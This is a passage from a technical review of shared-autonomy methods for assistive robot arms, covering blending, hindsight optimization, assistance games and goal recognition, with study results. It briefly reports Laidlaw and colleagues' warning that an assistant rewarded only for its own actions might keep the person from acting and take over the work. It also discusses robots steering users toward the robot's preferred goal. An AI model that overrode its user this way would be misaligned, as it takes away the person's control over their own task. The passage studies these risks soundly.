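0.84 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.16 × (−0.89, 0.45) ≈ (0.45, 0.67)

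This points about 34 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The tissues are at 45 degrees, so the robot moves mostly towards them but veers slightly towards the cup.

If the user does nothing, the robot pulls the hand forward from (0,0) with decreasing strength and stops at (0,4), where the objects are 3 decimetres away on either side and the pulls toward them cancel. From there the user only has to push left or right, so the whole trip is 4 + 3 = 7 decimetres for either object. If the robot instead picked an object at random and discovered a mistake only on arrival, the trip would be 5 decimetres after a right guess and 11 after a wrong one, an average of 8. At (0,4) no movement helps with both goals, so the pull grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, and hindsight optimization behaves much like confidence-based blending there.

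The robot adds its movement to the user's command, whereas blending scales the command down before combining it with the robot's. To keep the calculation fast, Javdani and colleagues calculate the cost of reaching each goal as if the user were about to let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone. An error in the user model can therefore distort the probability the robot assigns to each goal, but not the estimated cost of reaching it.

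### Faster grasping, but no clear preference

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) introduced the method and compared it with blending in a grasping study. The ten participants, nine men and one woman, all had experience in robotics. They used one joystick to move the robot's hand horizontally and another to raise or lower it, and picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Half started with blending and half with hindsight optimization, and nobody told them how either method worked.

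Participants grasped the objects faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). On a scale from 1 (preferring blending) to 7 (preferring hindsight optimization), their average rating was 2.9. This preference for blending was not statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant said hindsight optimization was a little faster after some practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

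The recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and gave only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, probably because it was approaching the right object by a different route than they wanted.

### A harder task with a fork

For the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and analysed data from 22. Participants used a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. A two-axis joystick controlled the arm in three modes. Once the fork was lined up, the robot speared the bite and served it automatically. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct steering, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. The order of the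 methods varied between participants.

| Measure | Hindsight optimization compared with blending | Hindsight optimization compared with direct steering |
|---|---|---|
| Success in getting the chosen bite | Higher (p = 0.0498) | Higher (p = 0.021) |
| Time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Mode switches | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Joystick movement | Less (p < 0.001) | Less (p < 0.001) |
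| Feeling of control | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p = 0.008) |
| Preference ranking | Higher (p = 0.006) | No significant difference |

Eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes with hindsight optimization. Blending, by contrast, was not significantly better than direct steering in success, time or mode switches. Full autonomy was the fastest, but several people disliked that they couldn't choose which bite they got.

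Participants felt less in control with hindsight optimization than with blending in both studies, but they preferred hindsight optimization only in the feeding study. Lining up the fork was probably hard enough that the extra help was worth some loss of control, which fits Dragan and Srinivasa's results. But the studies differed in more than difficulty. Roboticists used two joysticks in the grasping study, while members of the public used a joystick with modes in the feeding study. Participants in the feeding study also preferred hindsight optimization only to blending. On average they ranked direct steering above both blending and full autonomy, although those differences were not significant.

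In the study, when the camera located a bite slightly wrongly, hindsight optimization kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the participant tried to correct it. Some participants succeeded anyway. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect such a struggle and reduce its help.

### When an average of safe movements is unsafe

Averaging can be dangerous when there is an obstacle. Suppose a vase stands in front of the hand, the user steers to the left of it and the robot plans to pass on the right. Both routes are safe, but an even blend goes straight into the vase. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that changing α doesn't solve the problem. If the robot gets most of the weight, it overrides the user's safe choice, and if the user gets most of it, the robot gives hardly any help.

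Trautman proposed keeping several possible routes for the robot and for the user, and choosing the combination that best balances safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. In the vase example, the robot would give up its slightly better route on the right and help the user along the left. Trautman proved that linear blending is a special case of this method, and that blending is generally suboptimal when either party has more than one good route. The paper contains no experiments, but later researchers applied the method to wheelchair navigation, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025).

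Javdani and colleagues cite Trautman's objection as a reason to prefer hindsight optimization, which evaluates the robot's action together with the user's command before the arm moves. This answers the objection only if the cost function accounts for obstacles. If the vase is at (0,2) on the example table, the direct routes to the tissues and the cup both pass 1.2 decimetres from its centre, but the averaged pull from (0,0) is straight ahead, into the vase. If collisions had a high cost, that movement would have a high cost for every goal, and the robot would go around. The cost function in Javdani and colleagues' experiments depended only on the distance to the target, so it would not have prevented the collision.

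### Information the robot never seeks

Swapping the minimum and the average gives hindsight optimization another weakness. The robot calculates as though the goal is about to be revealed, so it places no value on actions that would help it find out the goal. A robot that did value such actions might move the hand to a place where the user would have to push in clearly different directions for different goals. In the example, the hand does end up in such a place, at (0,4), but only because of where the objects happen to be.

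Javdani and colleagues reply that users give commands all the time, so the robot gets the information without seeking it. They also expect that people would be frustrated by a robot that treated them as a source of answers. This seems right for a person who can push a joystick continuously, but it is less convincing for someone who tires quickly or uses a sip-and-puff switch, since their commands may be infrequent. Such a person might prefer one well-chosen question to a series of corrections.

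### People adapt to the robot

Blending and hindsight optimization, as described here, also both assume that the user steers as if the robot were not helping, which the studies show is false. In the grasping study, some people learned to leave most of the work to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa found that goals were harder to predict in the aggressive mode because participants steered less precisely. A user who relies on the robot gives it less evidence about their goal, and one who resists the robot's route may seem to want a different object.

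*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) includes this adaptation in the user model. The robot has information that one goal is better than another, for example because one of two bottles is too heavy to lift. It estimates both the user's current goal and their adaptability, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see where it is heading. If the user keeps pushing towards their original bottle, the estimate of adaptability falls and the robot switches to the user's goal. If the user starts to move with the robot, the estimate rises and the robot continues towards its own goal.

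A penalty for disagreement stops the robot from ignoring the user. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32. The robot therefore gained by insisting only if the user gave way within about three steps, since a fourth would bring the penalty to 1.28, more than the one-point difference between the goals.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then made the other one the better goal. One group worked with a robot that always went to the better bottle, another with a robot that always followed the user, and a third with the adaptive robot. Each participant did the task three times.

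With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the last attempt. Only 2 of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed them. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010), but not significantly more or less than the one that followed them. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results for other tasks, including social navigation.

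These results show that people will often follow a robot's lead, but that doesn't mean the robot should always lead. Participants probably had little reason to care which bottle went first. Steering someone away from a bottle the robot cannot lift is helpful, but steering them away from the drink they want would defeat the robot's purpose. The same method could do either, depending on which goal the designer marked as better.

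### Learning how much to help

In all the rules so far, a designer chooses the thresholds and cutoffs for α by hand. A robot can instead learn α from experience. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice made an early attempt in *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation* (2019). They recorded people steering a simulated gripper. Once they knew which object each person had wanted, they calculated how much help would have been best at each moment and trained a neural network to predict that amount. In a pilot with five people, the learned rule performed about as well as a hand-designed one.

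Their other pilot, with eight people and a hand-designed rule, shows a difficulty for learning α. They had trained the goal-prediction program on scenes without obstacles. When they added obstacles, participants curved around them, so the program often inferred the wrong goal and people had to "fight" the controller. Shared control was slightly slower than direct steering in these scenes.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a system that trains goal inference and the choice of α together. BRACE updates its belief with Bayes' rule and an exponential user model. A neural network then sets α from the full belief, the current state and the surroundings, such as nearby obstacles. The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different amounts of help and receives a numerical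 reward for good results. The reward also adjusts how BRACE infers the goal. Farhadi and colleagues had found that a belief could match the data well on average and still lead to the wrong amount of help at particular moments, such as too little in a narrow passage.

In a test of BRACE, 12 people used a gamepad to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. Each person tried five conditions. In one, they set the level of help themselves. Two others used existing systems: DQN, which learns to assist without an explicit list of goals, and IDA, which steps in only when it estimates that an expert program's action is better than the user's.

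| Condition | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Level set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

Farhadi and colleagues report a 36.3% relative gain over no assistance, a difference of 26.2 percentage points. BRACE's α averaged 0.28 at the start of a trial and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Participants rated the system highly, but Farhadi and colleagues credit much of their satisfaction to features such as the display of the inferred goal and current level of help. The ratings are therefore not evidence for the arbitration rule alone.

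The other two tests used simulated users. On a simulated two-jointed arm with noisy commands, BRACE reached 4.8 goals a minute, compared with 3.7 for IDA and 2.4 without help. When a simulated arm had to place a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. Training the inference together with the choice of α seems to matter. Success was 81.5% when Farhadi and colleagues kept the inference fixed after its initial training, and 94.9% when they let it continue to learn.

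BRACE still depends on a separately trained expert program to propose the robot's movement, and its network only sets how much weight that movement gets. Hindsight optimization also uses the belief to choose the movement, so it can help at (0,0). Farhadi and colleagues did not compare the two as assistance methods. They also left out confidence-based blending, and they describe Dragan and Srinivasa's α as fixed although it varied with confidence. They have not tested BRACE on a physical robot, and they screened participants in the cursor study for neurological diseases that could affect their movements. BRACE's user model may therefore need adjusting before it works for people with tremor or spasticity, and they list adapting the system to individual users with motor impairments as future work.

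## Assistance games: when the person can also teach the robot

The robots described so far mostly learn what their user wants from movements the user would have made anyway. But people who know a robot is watching can also choose movements to show it what they want. A user might push the stick firmly to the right at the start, just to make clear that they want the tissues. An assistance game models this situation as a game in which a person and a robot share one objective, but only the person knows what it is.

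### One objective that only the person knows

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues defined hidden-goal MDPs, in which an assistant sees a person's actions but not their goal. One intended use was helping people with disabilities do daily chores. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers someone's objective by watching them act alone. In the cooperative version, the person is a second player who may act differently because the robot is learning.

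The definition that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the state changes. It also has a parameter θ, which stands for the objective, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action and the robot's action. Reward is the opposite of cost, so higher is better. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, π_H for the person and π_R for the robot, with the highest expected total reward:

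J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the tabletop example, a_H is the person's push of the stick, a_R is the movement the robot adds, and θ is either "cup" or "tissues". Because the reward depends on who does what, θ can also include the person's wish to make the last movement themselves.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use the game to state the problem of value alignment precisely. A robot in such a game does well only if the person gets what they want, so its uncertainty about θ gives it a reason to watch the person and respond to corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding their assistant only for its own correct actions, as a shortcut. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward if it kept the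 person from acting and did the work itself. Many users of assistive robots would hate to have a robot take over in this way.

### Shared autonomy as a special case

If the designer fixes the person's policy in advance, only the robot's policy is left to find. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and colleagues that the game then becomes a POMDP for the robot alone, with θ as the hidden part of the state. It becomes the POMDP that Javdani and colleagues solve approximately with hindsight optimization when the person's policy is their user model and θ is one of a list of objects. A fixed policy can include reactions to the robot, such as undoing its mistakes, but Javdani and colleagues' simulated user ignores the robot.

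### A move that costs 1 and saves 4

Suppose the hand is at (0,0), the joystick starts in forward mode, and the user wants a tissue. The user makes one move, and then the robot either fetches one of the objects or does nothing. Fetching the right object saves the user 4 units of effort. Fetching the wrong one adds 6 units, because the user has to bring the hand back. The robot should fetch an object only if it is more than 60% sure the user wants it, since at 60% the expected effort saved equals the expected effort added (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6).

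The natural first move is straight ahead, which takes no extra effort but is an equally good start towards the cup, so the robot's belief stays at 50%. Fetching either object would gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average, so the robot does nothing. The user could instead push to the right first, which takes an extra mode switch and reduces the gain by 1. Someone who wanted the cup would have little reason to steer away from it, so the robot fetches the tissues. Teaching the robot therefore gains the user 4 − 1 = 3.

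The pair can do better still with a convention. If people who want a tissue push right and people who want the cup push straight ahead, the robot can take a straight push to mean "cup". Someone who wants the cup then gains the full 4, because pushing straight carries no penalty, and someone who wants a tissue still gains 3. But a user who doesn't know the convention and pushes straight ahead for a tissue gets the cup and loses 6.

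### Reading actions as signals

Fisac and colleagues describe a person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot as pedagogic, and a robot that interprets actions in this light as pragmatic. Their user model has the familiar exponential form:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q, the value of an action, now depends on the robot's belief b. An action can be valuable because it changes that belief and leads the robot to help. This makes the problem circular, since the best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions people choose. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of policies that fit each other, working backwards from the end of the task.

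One test of the idea used a simulated kitchen. In one case the person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it fails to work out the recipe. Given the same actions, the pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it helps make soup.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary approach. When the person's choices were much less reliable (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, so most of the advantage disappeared. This is a concern for users whose tremor or spasticity makes it hard to send a clear signal. The simulated people's behavior also matched the pragmatic robot's model of them exactly, so these figures are a best case.

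More than one convention can work. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a blue button and a red button used to request a blue object and a red object. Pressing blue for the red object works just as well if the person and the robot both expect it. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, but the obvious pairing is less clear for a joystick with four modes.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

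Choosing the best help is hard even when the person's policy is fixed. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for tasks of limited length, even when every action has a predictable result. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

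Fern and Tadepalli studied easier tasks, in which the person accepts the assistant's action if it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. In these tasks, a simple rule that considers only the immediate benefit does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. The gap is at most the entropy of the starting belief, which is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and only 4 bits for sixteen. An offer on a touchscreen is easy to ignore, but a robot arm that carries the user's only gripper towards the wrong object is not.

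### A building game with more than 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. In theirs, an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and there are ten block types, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

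A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. During training, AssistanceZero uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and picks a promising one. It can handle a huge number of goals because it doesn't need a separate calculation for each.

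With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then asked people to build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them.

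This is good evidence that a program can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions and corrections. It is weaker evidence about robot arms, because a robot that guesses wrong may spill a hot drink, while a wrong block in Minecraft takes one action to remove.

### Settling the goal in one round

Some games are easy to solve exactly. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

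A block at the side is the only correct move for A, but one of two equally good moves for B. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it therefore counts a side block as twice as likely under A:

new belief in A = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

where b is the old belief. If b is 20%, the new belief is only 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds B. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and also builds B. Someone who wants A can do nothing to get it, however precisely they act.

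A pragmatic robot also considers what someone who wants B would do. That person would do better to put a block on top, which rules out A, because the robot might misunderstand a side block. The robot therefore takes a side block to mean A. If the person always chooses the best action, the robot's belief in A rises from 20% to 100%. Both signals are also correct building moves, so teaching carries no penalty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal carries a penalty. The proof doesn't cover the tissue example, because the informative push carried a penalty of 1.

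They call the pragmatic robot corrigible because the person can bring about either shape, regardless of what the robot believed beforehand. In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The block game doesn't test whether the robot would stop when told to.

The result also depends on how precisely the person chooses. In one example using their formulas, the starting belief in A is 20% and the simulated robot has moderate precision (β = 1). A side block then raises the belief to 71% if the person's β is 5, but only to 31% if it is 1, in which case the robot still builds the wrong shape.

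### Learning over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In each round the person has a preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Over T rounds, their efficient algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand. Sixteen times as many rounds would therefore roughly halve the average shortfall per round in the first case and quarter it in the second. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

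These are the first guarantees of their kind, but they hold only if the person also follows an algorithm, which a user trying to get a drink will not do. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, so a household robot would need reliable feedback on how well it had done.

None of this work on teaching involved a physical robot. Fisac and colleagues used computed examples, as did Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Laidlaw and colleagues used a video game, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved theorems. Dragan and Srinivasa used real robot arms, as did Javdani and colleagues, but both groups built in the assumption that users would not teach the robot.

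### Assistance as a value alignment problem

In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) argues that all robotic assistance is a value alignment problem. But a person and a robot can also become aligned when the person adopts the robot's goal, as many people did in Nikolaidis and colleagues' bottle study. Newman therefore requires the robot to find out and carry out the person's preference.

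The argument relies largely on examples from housework. People disagree about how to load a dishwasher even though many manufacturers' manuals recommend a way, so a robot cannot infer the objective from the task alone. It has to learn the objective from the person, ideally from things they do anyway, such as moving a badly placed plate.

Newman models these chores as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. But a designer controls only the robot, so the game becomes a POMDP again, and Newman solves it with an approximation similar to hindsight optimization. This leaves out the person's reasons for teaching. The game framing therefore changes the definition of success more than the robot's calculations. That is still useful, because a robot that finishes quickly but in a way its user dislikes now counts as a failure. Newman recorded people steering a real arm in an eating task, but tested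 the method for learning from corrections in simulation and left a full robot system to future work.

### When the person states the wrong goal

An assistance game assumes that the person knows what they want. They may still ask for the wrong thing if they are mistaken about the robot. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) imagine someone who asks a robot for a cup of tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up and take the good leaves. The robot cannot climb ladders, so if it just pursues the stated goal, it will use the nearest leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard.

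The plan is useful even though the robot can't follow it. The robot simulates the plan in a model of what the user believes about the robot, and lists everything that would be true at the end: there is tea, the leaves are good, and the robot has used the ladder. The user's true goal must be in that list. If the robot can achieve the whole list, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it asks about individual items. Once the user says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can look for another way to make tea with good leaves.

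The program needed an average of 4.2 questions for the tea problem. On 25 standard planning problems, it needed none in 13 cases, but in one it asked an average of about 29, far too many for a person at home to answer. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) treats the choice of questions as an MDP and proves that the robot can ask first about possible subgoals it cannot achieve and still choose its questions optimally. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method also requires the robot to know exactly what the user believes about it, which may be as hard to find out as the goal.

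### Where the assumptions fail

The game has one human player, but many robots have to deal with several people. Newman gives the example of someone who uses a robot arm to eat with friends in a restaurant. The robot could just avoid bumping into the friends, or it could serve them too. If two members of a household want the dishwasher loaded differently, there is no single θ to infer. Someone has to decide whose wishes count before the game can be defined.

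People also change their minds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues partly address this by letting the preference change every round, but the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. They prove that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as when a user wants more help because the last attempt was tiring. People can also have conflicting wishes at the same moment. Newman mentions the motorcyclist who wants to be safe but doesn't want to wear a helmet. A robot that learns only from behaviour would miss the wish to be safe.

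The most disputed assumption is that the robot has a correct user model. Critics worry that pragmatic robots depend too much on whether the person is teaching. Suppose 20% of people in the block game want A and 80% want B. The ordinary robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right if everyone follows the convention. If nobody does, half the people who want B will start with a side block and get A, so it is right only 60% of the time. It beats the ordinary robot only if more than half the users follow the convention.

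Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, however accurate the model is. This is a good answer for someone who uses the same arm every day and can learn how it reacts, but a weaker one for a first-time user or someone who can't reliably make the move they intend.

Other researchers try to improve the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a builder model close to the exponential one predicted people's moves badly, with an error score of 12.2, compared with about 2 for models trained on recordings of people. Their best assistant came from a model that combined such recordings with planning. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) has the assistant infer the person's biases as well as their objective. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models what the person remembers,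 and its assistant can suggest an action, remind them of something or stay quiet. These approaches replace one fixed assumption with a range of possibilities, but each requires the robot to learn more from the same few signals.

Finally, the true objective has to be among the possible values of θ. If the person in the block game wants a third shape, the pragmatic robot can still become certain of A or B. A much larger set of goals helps, as in Minecraft, but the designers still have to define it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot can lose confidence and choose not to act when a person's action is very unlikely under every listed goal. This prevents some mistakes, but it leaves the person without help, and it fails when the unlisted goal starts with the same moves as a listed one.

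## Recognising goals that no one listed in advance

A robot that uses Bayes' rule divides all of its belief among the goals on its list. If the user's goal is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to one, so most of the belief goes to whichever listed goal fits the user's movements least badly.

Suppose the user of the example table wants a pair of glasses at (4,0), directly to the right of the hand, but the camera software has missed them. The robot's list contains only the tissues at (3,4) and the cup at (−3,4). The user steers straight to the right. With the path-based formula and β = 1, the robot gives the tissues a probability of 91% after 2 decimetres and 98% when the hand reaches the glasses. By then the route to the tissues has grown from 5 decimetres to 8.1, and hardly anyone who wanted a tissue would go that way. The probability is still high because the formula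 only compares the tissues with the cup, and the route to the cup has grown even more. If the glasses had been on the list, the robot would have given them 96% at that point.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) produced this failure with a simulated JACO arm that followed an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, and a rule that set its share of control by that belief would have left the user with no control. Measuring confidence by distance is safer because the robot then helps only near a listed goal. This method still failed when the path to the unlisted goal passed close to a listed one.

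### Noticing that no listed goal fits

Zurek and colleagues' remedy is to estimate β, the assumed precision of the user, rather than fix it in advance. For each listed goal, the robot finds the value of β that best explains the user's movements so far. A user steering towards a listed goal will seem precise when the robot assumes that goal, but a user steering towards an unlisted one will seem careless whichever goal the robot assumes.

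Once β can vary, the correction factor in the path formula matters, because it contains β. For t commands with k independent directions each, the logarithm of the path's probability is −β × detour + (tk ÷ 2) ln β, plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives β = tk ÷ (2 × detour). Zurek and colleagues also add a constant λ, which keeps the estimate finite when there is no detour:

estimated β = tk ÷ (2 × (λ + detour))

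They call this estimate situational confidence. The robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β, or zero if β is below 1.

On the example table, let λ = 1 and each command move the hand one decimetre in two dimensions. After four commands straight towards the tissues, the detour is zero, β is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and the robot supplies 75% of the movement. After four commands towards the unlisted glasses, the detour for the tissues is 3.1 and β is 8 ÷ 8.2 = 0.97. The robot therefore leaves the user in full control, even though its belief in the tissues is 98%. These figures depend on the scale of the cost function, so a designer would have to tune that scale.

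Eleven people, mostly with technical backgrounds, tried the method by steering the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method did about as well as confidence-based blending. When the goal or the skill was missing, participants needed less effort (p = 0.0005) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005) than with blending, but only about as well as with no help. Participants then demonstrated each new task five times, and the robot learned a cost function and added it to its list. With the learned function, pouring took significantly less effort than it did unaided (p < 0.0001).

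The method has a serious weakness for users with tremor. The path already travelled cancels out when the robot compares two goals, but it counts in full when the robot calculates β. If a user who wants a tissue needs four shaky commands to get 2 decimetres closer, the detour is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 and β falls to 1.33. The robot's share drops from 75% to 25%. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator with a known goal may seem to be doing something new. Unless the designer adjusts the scale for each person, the robot will withdraw help from the users who need it most.

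A robot can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that the user's goal is missing from its list. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed situational confidence for robots that learn from people pushing on their arms. They warn that a wrong hypothesis can explain someone's input fairly well, especially when the robot has a wide range of hypotheses. A longer list therefore leaves out fewer goals but makes a missing one harder to detect.

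### CASPER: a new list for every scene

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, generate the list from what the robot sees. They use a vision-language model, a large model trained on images and text that can name objects and suggest plausible tasks in a scene. Their robot has two arms and a wheeled base, and it works in five steps:

1. Image-recognition software finds the objects in view, without training for the particular task.
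2. The vision-language model lists tasks the user might want, each pairing a skill with an object, such as picking up the apple. It leaves out tasks that are impossible at the moment, such as putting something down with an empty gripper.
3. While the user steers, the model receives a series of recent camera images, with marks on the objects and an arrow showing the gripper's movement. It picks the likeliest task from the list.
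4. Several copies of this request run in parallel. The robot makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree.
5. The robot announces the task aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it by pressing a key. If the user accepts, one of eight programmed skills carries out the task and then returns control.

Steps 2 to 4 run in the background, so the user can keep steering. The model's general knowledge helps when the nearest object isn't the one the user wants. In one test, the gripper was carrying a jar of pasta and was closer to a box of sweetener than to a pan. Older methods predicted that the user wanted to pour the pasta into the sweetener box, while CASPER chose the pan.

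Thirteen able-bodied people used the robot to fetch and pour pasta, move a toy to another room and open several kinds of door. The study compared CASPER with unaided steering, a nearest-goal rule and a recursive Bayesian filter based on distance.

| Method | Average success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided steering | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Nearest-goal rule | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian filter | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
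| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

CASPER was significantly more successful than all three (p < 0.05). The two older methods could only choose between objects, so Liu and colleagues let CASPER choose the skill for them. Both methods still did much worse than no assistance, which shows how much harm wrong guesses do when the robot carries out whole tasks. One participant who used the Bayesian filter asked, "Would it accelerate towards me and hit me?"

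Participants rated CASPER higher than the other methods on every question about satisfaction, but some found it slow to respond. Its accuracy improved with more steering input, up to about 100 time steps, so earlier suggestions would have been less accurate. Sometimes the robot identified the task correctly but failed partway and left the arm in a position that was harder to steer from. The agreement check reduced false predictions, but it only tests whether the model's answers are consistent, so it cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The possible goals are also limited, because each must pair an object with one of CASPER's eight skills. CASPER can offer to pick up an unfamiliar object, for example, but not to wipe a table, because it has no wiping skill.

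### Goals as particles

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets both lists grow. It uses a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and replaces them as the situation changes. Each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven".

A large language model proposes the goals from a written description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected. The robot collects many independent proposals and groups those that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it estimates how likely the next proposal is to be one it has already seen:

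coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed only once ÷ total number of proposals)

If 2 of 40 proposals are goals that appear only once, coverage is 95%, and the robot stops collecting proposals. It drops those two goals and gives each remaining goal a starting weight proportional to how often the model proposed it.

The user's joystick commands then change the weights. For each goal, the robot works out the movement it would make to help and compares its direction with the user's average command over the past second. The closer the match, the more weight the goal gains. No goal's weight can exceed 95%, so the robot can recover when the user changes their mind. Once a goal's weight passes 80%, the robot starts to help, but it supplies only a tenth of the blended command. The user always opens and closes the gripper.

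If the user's command points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals. This test is quite lenient. On the example table, a push towards the unlisted glasses at (4,0) starts only 53 degrees away from the direction of the tissues, so the robot would not rule out the tissues until the hand had moved more than 3 decimetres. The small share of control and the stream of new proposals therefore probably protect the user more than the test does.

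To help with a goal, the robot runs a short program that the language model has written from basic commands, such as moving the robot's hand to a position. When the user corrects the movement, the robot records the corrected path as a few waypoints, and the model uses them to rewrite the program for next time. If no program exists yet, the user steers the robot through the task once, and the model writes one from that example.

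### Why 11 of 12 people preferred it

Fu and colleagues recruited 12 people from a university campus, with an average age of 22, to do tabletop tasks with a joystick. Participants compared the particle filter with unaided steering, CASPER and SAPS. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends the user's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

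Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the particle filter, and one preferred unaided steering. On familiar tasks, for which the robot had programs or training, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less time than CASPER or SAPS. It took about as long as unaided steering, but participants spent less of that time operating the joystick. This reduction in effort may matter more than speed to someone who tires easily.

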